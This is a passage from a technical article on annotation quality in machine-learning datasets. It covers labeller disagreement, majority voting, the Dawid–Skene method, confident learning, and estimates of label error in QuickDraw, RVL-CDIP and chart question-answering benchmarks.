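| Impossibility: the example leaves something out | The image is too blurred to read the axis | Reprocess or drop the example |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on values or opinions | One person leads with the crash in bus trips and another with the slow climb | Clearer instructions or categories |
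| Identity: the wrong kind of labeller answered | A chatbot fills in a survey of people's preferences | Remove the labeller |

How to remedy subjectivity is debatable. Telling caption writers to lead with the biggest change would make them agree, but only because they would no longer choose what to put first.

Repeat ratings, such as those Harrison and colleagues collected, can help distinguish error from taste, but few projects collect them. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-processing papers that found only 56 reporting repeat ratings. One of their interviewees seemed never to have heard of the practice. They also describe earlier research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. If the instructions caused the disagreement, new workers would have disagreed too.

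### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine labels is to keep the one that most people chose. If three people each have an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five people it is right 94% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, adding labellers makes a majority vote less accurate when most people make the same mistake. If each labeller has only a 40% chance of noticing that an axis is logarithmic, most of a group of three will notice it 35% of the time, and most of a group of 101 only about 2% of the time.

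Small panels also produce ties, and the rule for breaking them can decide the result. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, three judges reviewed each prompt's three answers and could accept any number of them. When the researchers picked a single winner for each of the 107 prompts, answer A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times. Yet a majority of judges accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Ties probably explain much of A's lead, although the researchers present it as a distortion caused by choosing one winner. B received more acceptances than A (220 against 212), so A would be unlikely to win this often unless ties went to whichever answer came first. A chart project that asks three people to accept or reject captions could easily produce a similar false ranking.

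### The Dawid–Skene method

Majority voting gives a careful labeller and a careless one equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their example was the compilation of patients' medical records. For a question such as whether a chart's axis is logarithmic, the method has four steps:

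1. Guess the true answers, for example by taking the share of labellers who said yes to each chart.
2. Estimate each person's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. Update the guesses, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes the same alternation for a quicker variant, and *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives formulas for questions with two answers. Let $q_n$ be the current probability that the true answer for chart $n$ is yes, and let $x_{nk}$ be 1 if labeller $k$ said yes and 0 if they said no. Step 2 is then

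$$s_k = \frac{\sum_n q_n x_{nk}}{\sum_n q_n}, \qquad t_k = \frac{\sum_n (1-q_n)(1-x_{nk})}{\sum_n (1-q_n)}$$

where $s_k$ is how often the person says yes when the answer is yes, and $t_k$ is how often they say no when it is no. For example, suppose someone said yes to two charts with current probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and no to a third with a probability of 0.3. Their $s_k$ would be 1.7/2.0, or 0.85.

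Step 3 multiplies together the chances of everyone's answers, first assuming that the true answer is yes and then assuming that it is no:

$$q_n = \frac{\prod_k s_k^{x_{nk}}(1-s_k)^{1-x_{nk}}}{\prod_k s_k^{x_{nk}}(1-s_k)^{1-x_{nk}} + \prod_k t_k^{1-x_{nk}}(1-t_k)^{x_{nk}}}$$

This version assumes that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Suppose two people who are right 60% of the time say that an axis is linear, and one person who is right 95% of the time says that it is logarithmic. The chance of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the axis is logarithmic, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is linear. The probability that it is logarithmic is therefore 0.152/0.170, or about 89%, although a majority vote would give linear. Eight people who are right 60% of the time would be needed to outweigh the one who is right 95% of the time.

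Dawid–Skene works well when each item has a right answer and labellers make errors independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve labellers, two of whom were usually wrong. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. When mediocre labellers replaced the two bad ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Better labels may not change a project's conclusions, though. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports a simulation in which up to 40% of the labellers were hostile. Dawid–Skene scored the AI systems under test much more accurately than majority voting did, but both methods ranked the systems correctly more than 98.8% of the time.

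Labellers don't always make independent errors. If ten crowd workers paste in answers from the same chatbot, they will agree with each other almost every time, and the method is likely to rate them as highly reliable. The method also needs many labels from each person. Most VisJudge-Bench workers rated 15 charts, but a full table of error rates for a five-point scale has 20 numbers to estimate for each person and each quality.

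### What happens when most of the pool shares a taste

On subjective tasks, the Dawid–Skene method can treat a common preference as the correct answer. Suppose five people compare two captions for each of several hundred charts. One caption gives statistics (L2) and the other explains causes (L4), and they appear as A and B in random order. Four people choose the L4 caption 90% of the time, and the fifth chooses the L2 caption 90% of the time. The rankings that Lundgard and Satyanarayan collected suggest that a blind reader might choose as the fifth person does.

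The L4 caption wins the first majority vote on about 95% of charts. Measured against those results, the four people look about 90% accurate and the fifth about 15%. Further rounds lower the fifth person's apparent accuracy to about 10%.

Dawid–Skene then counts the fifth person's votes as evidence for the opposite answer, which is worse than ignoring them. With only two possible answers, someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time, because the analyst can reverse their answers. If the other four split two against two on a chart and the fifth chooses the L2 caption, a majority vote would pick L2, but Dawid–Skene gives the L4 caption a 90% probability of being better. If four of the five had shared the fifth person's taste, the method would have favoured the L2 captions just as strongly.

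*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated a larger version of this problem, with 150 labellers split 80/20 between two groups. As the groups disagreed on a larger share of items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods kept recovering the majority's labels but got worse at recovering the minority's. This is largely unavoidable, since a single label can't match both groups when they disagree. The simulation is more useful as a warning about judging labellers. MACE, one of the related methods, estimated their competence much less accurately than a method that allowed for group differences (a correlation with the true values of 0.58, against 0.81), so a manager who relied on it could dismiss good labellers.

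Munir and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which researchers treat people as faulty instruments that all measure the same thing. Their review is a better guide to this criticism than to how often projects make the mistake, because more than half of its 346 papers came from two conferences on how people use computers. Only 18 came from NeurIPS, a very large machine-learning conference whose papers had to pass a stricter filter.

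Gold items can keep the method from settling on an error that labellers share. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, researchers fixed the answers to a trusted subset and used them to set each labeller's starting error rates. That would help with axes that most people misread. For the captions, though, somebody would first have to decide whether L2 or L4 was correct.

### Keeping more than one answer

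One alternative is to keep the distribution of labels. If seven out of ten people prefer a caption, the dataset records 70% instead of only marking that caption as the winner, and a model can learn to predict that share. Storing labels already collected costs almost nothing, but measuring the shares accurately is expensive because it takes many labels per item. With three labels, the recorded share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the true share is 70%, ten labels give a standard error of 14 percentage points and a hundred give about 5.

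Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that a representative distribution of labels requires dozens, if not hundreds, of labellers per example. They mention a study with 641 labellers but only 15 examples. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of methods that preserve disagreement, cites a similar conclusion, that each item needs many good judgments. The chart ratings in Chart-to-Experience show the same trade-off between labels per item and number of items, with 36 scores per factor for each chart but only 36 charts.

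These numbers matter more for testing than for training. A model can learn roughly how often people prefer L4 captions from thousands of charts with one label each, because it generalises between similar charts. But checking the model's prediction for a particular chart requires more than one label for that chart.

A distribution of labels also includes careless answers. If 90% of attentive people prefer one of two captions, and a fifth of the labellers click at random, about 82% of the recorded labels will favour that caption. The distribution also describes only the people who labelled the data, so a developer who wants the target population's views may still need to reweight by group.

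Another option is to train a model to predict each labeller's answers. Röttger and colleagues cite research on abusive language in which such models predicted the combined label better than models trained only on combined labels. Developers can also choose whose predictions to count, creating a simulated jury. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the jury's make-up altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

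Such a model needs many labels from each person, and the 15 charts rated by a VisJudge-Bench worker are probably too few to learn that worker's taste. The raters in Parrish and colleagues' first task each judged more than 4,700 image–label pairs on average. The model also stores a profile of each labeller's opinions, which might be sensitive, and it can't predict the views of people unlike any of the labellers.

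Grouping labellers reduces the data needed from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes clustering labellers by how often they agree, which doesn't require personal details. However, people who all take the same shortcut could also form a cluster. Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, estimates one label per known group, along with each labeller's reliability. In their simulations, it recovered 92% of a minority's labels from five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of the pool. When the minority made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item.

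On real ratings of text, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted people's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority votes. The choice of method made no significant difference for offensiveness. NUTMEG is designed to protect minorities, but the researchers left out any group that had supplied 5% or less of the labels, which excluded the smallest minorities.

### Guidelines that impose one view or record many

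Röttger and colleagues argue that a project should decide before collecting labels whether it wants one view or many. Labellers apply a single view, set out in detail, under prescriptive guidelines and give their own view under descriptive ones. The researchers tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

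| Group | What labellers had to decide | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether they personally felt that a post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Whether it met those criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Going by these figures, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the descriptive group. The short definition didn't help, and the control group tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group. A chart project that defines a good caption in one sentence will probably also get labels that reflect its labellers' personal tastes.

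The agreement score of 0.78 shows that people can apply someone else's rules consistently, but not that the rules are good. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in having the rules in writing, because outsiders can then challenge them. Writing the rules and training people to use them takes work. Facebook's moderation guidelines, for instance, ran to 300 pages. Descriptive labels are easier to request but harder to check, because a surprising answer may be an honest opinion or a slip, and a low kappa doesn't distinguish the two.

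Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 hate-speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and concluded that small, selected teams suit prescriptive guidelines, while large, varied crowds suit descriptive ones. ChartNet's trained labellers and Community Alignment's thousands of contributors roughly fit that division.

VisJudge-Bench mixes the two approaches. Its detailed scoring rules are prescriptive, but it presents the results as representative of people's judgments. Röttger and colleagues warn against this kind of mixture because a user can't tell whether a low score means that the chart broke a rule or that three people disliked it.

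*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each example. If two people gave a chart different scores, a reviewer could then see whether they had applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently. Recording the guideline takes extra time on every label, and it would add little for questions of pure taste, which have no guideline to cite.

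### The case for a single standard

Some questions have a right answer, and recording every answer people give to them would preserve mistakes. The lowest point in the bus chart is 1.2 million trips. If three people out of ten write 2.1 million, a model shouldn't learn to give that answer 30% of the time. The objection to treating labellers as "noisy sensors" has little force here, because a labeller reading an axis is a kind of measuring instrument. Munir and colleagues limit their claim that the correct label is a distribution to subjective areas such as safety and identity.

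For questions like this, Röttger and colleagues describe disagreement as a call to action, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. For example, two people might read the same point as 3.6 and 3.7 million because it falls between gridlines. The project can solve this by accepting any reading within a stated margin, and need not treat the two values as different perspectives.

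A single standard can also make sense for questions without a right answer. A company may want every chart in its reports to follow one house style, and a captioning tool usually has to return one caption even if its users disagree. Three of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they needed one final label per example, and several believed their data were genuinely ambiguous.

A question can look factual and still lack a single answer. Parrish and colleagues combined the results of two tasks and found that 38.5% of their 10,668 image–label pairs had no clear answer, meaning that neither "yes" nor "no" reached two thirds of the raters' answers. For the label "bird", the share was just over half. The photographs were unusually hard because contest participants had picked them as likely to confuse image-recognition software, so the figure would be much lower for ordinary pictures.

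The wording of the question also affected the answers. The first task asked whether the label fitted the image, and the second asked whether a machine had labelled it correctly. Of the 8,326 pairs in both tasks, 35.8% changed between "yes", "no" and "no clear answer", but only 15 pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. Different people did the second task, so the new wording can't explain all the changes. Still, a project that published only the first set of answers would have made many of them look more certain than they were.

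Sketches raise the same difficulty, since raters may disagree about whether an artistic picture of a bird counts as a bird. A rater looking at a rough doodle of a handset could give different answers to "Is this a phone?" and "Was this person trying to draw a phone?" A project can set one standard by choosing one of those questions and explaining it to all raters.

Chart captions call for both approaches. A project can hold every number in a caption to one standard while keeping annotators' differing judgments about which trend matters most. If it needs a single label for each example, it can still publish the individual labels alongside, since nobody can recover them from a majority vote.

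## Finding wrong labels in finished datasets

Few teams have the resources to recheck every label in a finished dataset. Checking the 50 million drawings in the public QuickDraw release at five seconds each would take one person about 70,000 hours. Confident learning reduces the work by using a model to identify the labels most likely to be wrong. Unlike the Dawid–Skene method, it needs only one label per example and no record of who supplied it.

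### How confident learning works

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, combined several earlier ideas into one method. For a sketch dataset in which each class is a word such as "phone", it has five steps:

1. Split the drawings into several parts, train a model on all but one part, and have it give class probabilities for the part left out. Repeat until every drawing has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
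2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of $j$ among the drawings that carry that label.
3. For each drawing, find the classes whose thresholds its probabilities reach. If there are several, take the most probable one as the likely true class. Count how many drawings with label $i$ seem to belong to class $j$.
4. Scale up these counts to match the number of drawings with each label. The share for which $i$ and $j$ differ is the estimated error rate.
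5. Rank the drawings by how far the probability of their own label falls below that of the best alternative. Send the top of the list to people, taking as many drawings as the estimated number of errors.

With $X_j$ as the set of drawings that carry label $j$, the threshold in step 2 is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "phone" and 0.8 for "dumbbell". If a drawing labelled "phone" has a probability of 0.85 for dumbbell and 0.1 for phone, it counts as a dumbbell with the wrong label. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.25, it reaches neither threshold, and step 3 leaves it out. Suppose also that 1,000 drawings are labelled "phone", and step 3 counts 600 of them as phones and 30 as dumbbells. Step 4 scales the 30 up to 1,000 × 30/630, or about 48. Separate thresholds help because models are often overconfident about some classes, and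 the threshold for such a class rises with its probabilities.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class, so every dumbbell has the same chance of being labelled "phone", whatever it looks like. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that, under this assumption, the method can find the errors exactly if each label is more likely for its own class than for any other and the model's probabilities are accurate enough. The assumption is reasonable for slips of the mouse, but much less so for mistakes that many people make about the same kind of example.

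### How many QuickDraw drawings are wrong?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets, including all 50,426,266 drawings in the public QuickDraw release. The method flagged 6,825,383 of the drawings as possibly mislabelled. They showed a random 2,500 of these to Mechanical Turk workers, with five workers reviewing each drawing. Each worker chose between the original word, the model's suggestion, both and neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the original word, the label counted as an error.

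By that rule, 1,870 of the 2,500 were errors, or 74.8%. If the same rate holds for all the flagged drawings, about 5.1 million are errors, or 10.12% of the dataset. The random error from checking only 2,500 drawings puts the figure between about 9.9% and 10.4%, but the estimate depends much more on what counts as an error.

| What the workers saw | Drawings | Estimated share of QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|
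| A majority saw the model's suggestion instead | 1,047 | 5.7% |
| A majority saw neither | 240 | 1.3% |
| A majority saw both | 20 | 0.1% |
| No majority for any answer | 563 | 3.0% |

The first two rows are the most likely to be real errors, and together make up about 7% of the dataset. The 20 drawings that showed both objects do contain what the player had to draw. The 563 drawings with no majority were ambiguous, at least to these viewers.

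Even the 7% is debatable, because whether a label is wrong depends on how the data will be used. Players get the word before they draw, so it is nearly always what they were trying to draw. Suppose a player given the word "phone" draws only a handset. If three of the five workers take it for a dumbbell, the drawing is counted among the 1,047. It is a bad example for a tool that generates clear pictures of phones. But "phone" is still the right label for a tool that has to guess what people mean by their doodles, and changing it to "dumbbell" would introduce an error.

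A panel of five is also small. If 60% of people would recognise a drawing, there is still a 32% chance that fewer than three of five workers will. The opposite mistake is just as likely for a drawing that 40% of people would recognise.

### Why 10% is a lower bound

Nobody checked the 43.6 million unflagged drawings, so the estimate treats them all as correct. Northcutt and colleagues tested that assumption on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They first estimated an error rate of about 6%, counting only the errors found among flagged images. Experts then reviewed one random unflagged image from each category and found that 16% had label errors. Since about 89% of the images were unflagged, this added about 14 percentage points and raised the estimate to around 20%.

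Checking the unflagged drawings would probably raise QuickDraw's error estimate by less than it raised ImageNet's. In more than half of the errors among the unflagged ImageNet photographs, both labels applied, and few doodles show two objects. But if even 5% of the unflagged drawings failed the five-worker test, the total would be over 14%.

A full review would find at least 10%, within sampling error, only if it defined errors the same way. A review that excluded ambiguous drawings would start from the 7% instead and could find more or less than 10%.

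### What a full review of RVL-CDIP found

The best test of how much confident learning misses comes from RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven volunteer students spent about two years inspecting every page, and the project lead reviewed each label they rejected or were unsure about. They found errors in 10.5% of the labels and were unsure about another 1%.

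In the 40,000-page test set, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or uncertain. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the same pages with eleven models, and it estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model. With the default settings, it flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

A much simpler rule, flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label, did better but still found only 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels. A similar proportion of its flags were correct.

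Larson and Leach argue that the models miss errors because the errors follow patterns, which the models learn. The original release had no written definitions of the categories, and the same confusions recur throughout the dataset. Of the pages wrongly labelled "letter" that the reviewers could move to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on many such pages learns to label them as letters with high confidence, so it is unlikely to flag them. The most accurate of the eleven models found the smallest share of the errors, which fits this explanation.

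For example, hundreds of the scans are placeholders with a notice that the image isn't available online, and most of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set. Confident learning could flag the 11 with other labels, but its suggested correction, "advertisement", would be wrong.

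The reviewers' standard is open to question, because Larson and Leach had to write the category definitions themselves, and they acknowledge that the line between letters and memos is often unclear. Agreement between reviewers on a sample of 1,500 pages was good but not perfect (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74). Confident learning suggests one of the 16 categories, but about half of the errors were pages that fitted none of them. It did only slightly better on errors for which the reviewers had found a correct category.

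Confident learning is therefore more useful for finding errors than for counting them. The flagged RVL-CDIP pages were three to five times as likely as an average page to have a wrong label, so checking them first saves time. A random sample gave a far more accurate estimate of the overall error rate. An earlier check of 1,000 training pages per category put the rate at 9.8%, and the full review of the training pages found 10.5%.

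QuickDraw's estimate is unlikely to be off by as much. If confident learning had found less than a quarter of the errors there too, over 40% of the drawings would be wrong. Unclear categories probably matter less in QuickDraw because the game gives players the word, and careless or unfinished doodles are closer to the random errors that the method handles well. But the method could still miss an error that many players make, such as writing "cat" instead of drawing one, because with enough examples the model will learn to classify the written word as a cat.

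### Audits of chart questions

Confident learning needs a fixed list of classes, but the answer to a chart question can be any number or phrase. Audits of chart questions often use a looser version of the method, checking the questions where models disagree with the recorded answer.

*DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, describes such an audit of 33 datasets. The team ran 27 models with between one and ten billion parameters and picked out the questions that all of them got wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then judged each of these with the recorded answer in front of it. The team removed any question that it considered ambiguous, wrongly answered or too low in resolution. These are the results for charts and infographics:

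| Question set | Questions | Checked by the judge | Removed | Removed, as a share of all questions | Removed, as a share of those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 36 | 1.4% | 63% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% | 48% |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 1,000 | 69 | 23 | 2.3% | 33% |
| CharXiv, descriptive | 4,000 | 37 | 17 | 0.4% | 46% |
| InfoVQA | 2,801 | 37 | 12 | 0.4% | 32% |

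The share of all questions that the judge rejected is twelve times as high in ChartQAPro as in ChartQA, but the comparison is misleading because the judge checked over a third of ChartQAPro and only about 2% of ChartQA. It checked more of ChartQAPro because the questions are harder and all the models failed far more of them. Among the questions it checked, the judge rejected a larger share of ChartQA's.

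The removal rates also combine ambiguous questions with wrong answers. In ChartQAPro, the judge marked 234 questions as ambiguous and 190 as having a wrong answer, with some in both groups. By the judge's count, a little under 10% of the set had a wrong answer.

These percentages could be too low or too high. If a single small model made the same mistake as the labeller, such as reading a logarithmic axis as linear, the question counted as solved and never reached the judge. The judge could also reject good questions, a risk the DatologyAI team accepted because it had plenty of other questions.

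For *ChartGaze* (2025), a dataset of where people look while answering chart questions, participants flagged 22 of 593 ChartQA questions (3.7%) as ambiguous or incorrect. The 95% interval, about 2.5% to 5.5%, is above DatBench's 1.4%. The 593 questions weren't necessarily typical of ChartQA, but one would expect this gap if checking only the questions that every model failed misses many errors.

The participants flagged only 2.0% of the 4,811 model-generated questions, but the recorded answers to the rest were not necessarily right. In a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4o's answer matched the majority answer of seven people 93 times. Pairs of people agreed only about 84% of the time on average, so some of the seven mismatches may be questions on which people also disagree.

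Other audits are more useful for showing what kinds of error occur than for showing how often. *ChartREG++* (2026) reports two kinds in ChartLens-ChartQA, where each answer comes with marks on the relevant part of the chart. Some marks on line charts were in the wrong place, and some questions mentioned things that the chart didn't show, such as a rise in Welsh GDP. *Visual Self-Refine* (2026) comes with a list of faulty examples in ChartQA-SE, a set for testing whether models can read the data out of a chart.

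Two people can mark an answer differently without either being wrong. In *RefChartQA* (2025), two reviewers sometimes found several valid ways to mark an answer. For a question about which category contributes most to a total, one person might mark the legend and another the bar. If a dataset stores only one of these, a model that chooses the other will score lower.

Error rates in the *ChartGalaxy++* (2026) test set varied with the kind of label. Before correcting the set, the team found mistakes in 0.39% of the transcribed pieces of text, 0.12% of those containing numbers, and about 3.1% of the labels that described a chart element or gave its role. The errors also came in clusters. In one chart, 98 decorative dots had been described as data points, which accounts for about 3% of the mistakes in descriptions and roles. An audit of a few charts could easily miss such a cluster or greatly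 exaggerate its importance.

When a model disagrees with a label, the label is worth checking, but it may be right. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) reports on 100 such disagreements over questions about images. The model was wrong in 45, the label was wrong in 37, and 18 were ambiguous. A committee of AI judges rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but it also rejected a third of the correct labels in the cases where the model was wrong. Using that committee to clean the dataset automatically would have removed some of the most useful training examples, because the model still gets them wrong.

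Audits of this kind also can't give an overall error rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, concentrated on questions where one system had answered confidently but scored zero. According to the paper, the error rate for the whole set is still unmeasured, and measuring it would require a random audit.

### When cleaning removes a rare drawing style

Correcting labels can improve a model considerably. Every model that Larson and Leach retrained on their corrected labels became more accurate on documents from other sources, by 1.6 to 9.6 percentage points when each category counted equally. But they had people review every page, and a developer who relies on a model to flag wrong labels could delete good but unusual examples.

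In the earlier example, some drawings of dumbbells look just like phone handsets, and a perfectly trained model gives a drawing of that shape a 71% probability of being a dumbbell and a 29% probability of being a phone. If the threshold for "dumbbell" is 70%, step 3 counts every drawing of that shape labelled "phone" as an error. Once the developer deletes these drawings, only dumbbells remain among the drawings of that shape, and a retrained model will be almost certain that a handset is a dumbbell.

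If people in one country draw handsets much more often than people elsewhere, this cleaning removes more of their drawings than anyone else's. QuickDraw is at risk because Americans made about two fifths of the full collection, so the model learns what a normal phone looks like largely from their drawings. The risk is greatest when a local style resembles some other object, because a drawing the model can't recognise usually has a low probability for every class and is less likely to reach another class's threshold.

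Human reviewers should recognise that some of these drawings are correctly labelled. Workers found no label error in 630 of the 2,500 flagged QuickDraw drawings, and in the other datasets they confirmed the labels of unusual images such as a view from inside an aeroplane's cockpit. But Northcutt and colleagues also showed workers the examples of each class that the model was most confident about. Those examples are likely to be in the common style, so a worker comparing a handset with a row of smartphones and a row of dumbbells might well choose the model's label, "dumbbell".

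Having five people check all 6.8 million flagged drawings would take about 47,000 hours and cost $340,000, at Northcutt and colleagues' rate of $7.20 an hour and five seconds per judgment. Deleting them all would cost nothing but would remove about 1.7 million drawings that workers would have accepted.

Captions carry a similar risk. If a developer drops the captions to which a model assigns the lowest probability, Ben's true description of the slow climb in bus trips might be among the first removed, while Anna's wrong figure could easily remain because it appears in an otherwise ordinary sentence about the crash.

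This is an argument about what cleaning could do, not a measured effect. The closest evidence is Sattigeri and colleagues' power-outlet classifier, which rejected good British drawings more often than good Canadian ones. Because QuickDraw labels drawings by country, a researcher could test this more directly by running confident learning on the whole public release and comparing the share of drawings flagged in each country for the same set of words.

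A higher flag rate in one country wouldn't be enough to prove the point, since its players might have drawn more carelessly or used worse devices. The researcher would also need to show a random sample of each country's drawings, flagged and unflagged, to people who live there. These viewers should say what they see without any examples or suggestions from the model. The number to compare is then

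$$P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{local viewers see the original word},\ \text{country } c)$$

If this rate were 5% for the United States and 10% for Kenya, about 500 recognisable drawings from each country would be enough to detect the difference, which would be three times its standard error. The researcher could then retrain the model on equal numbers of drawings from each country and repeat the comparison. If the gap shrank, the shortage of Kenyan drawings in the original training data would be a likely cause, and a developer should have local viewers check flagged Kenyan drawings before deleting any.
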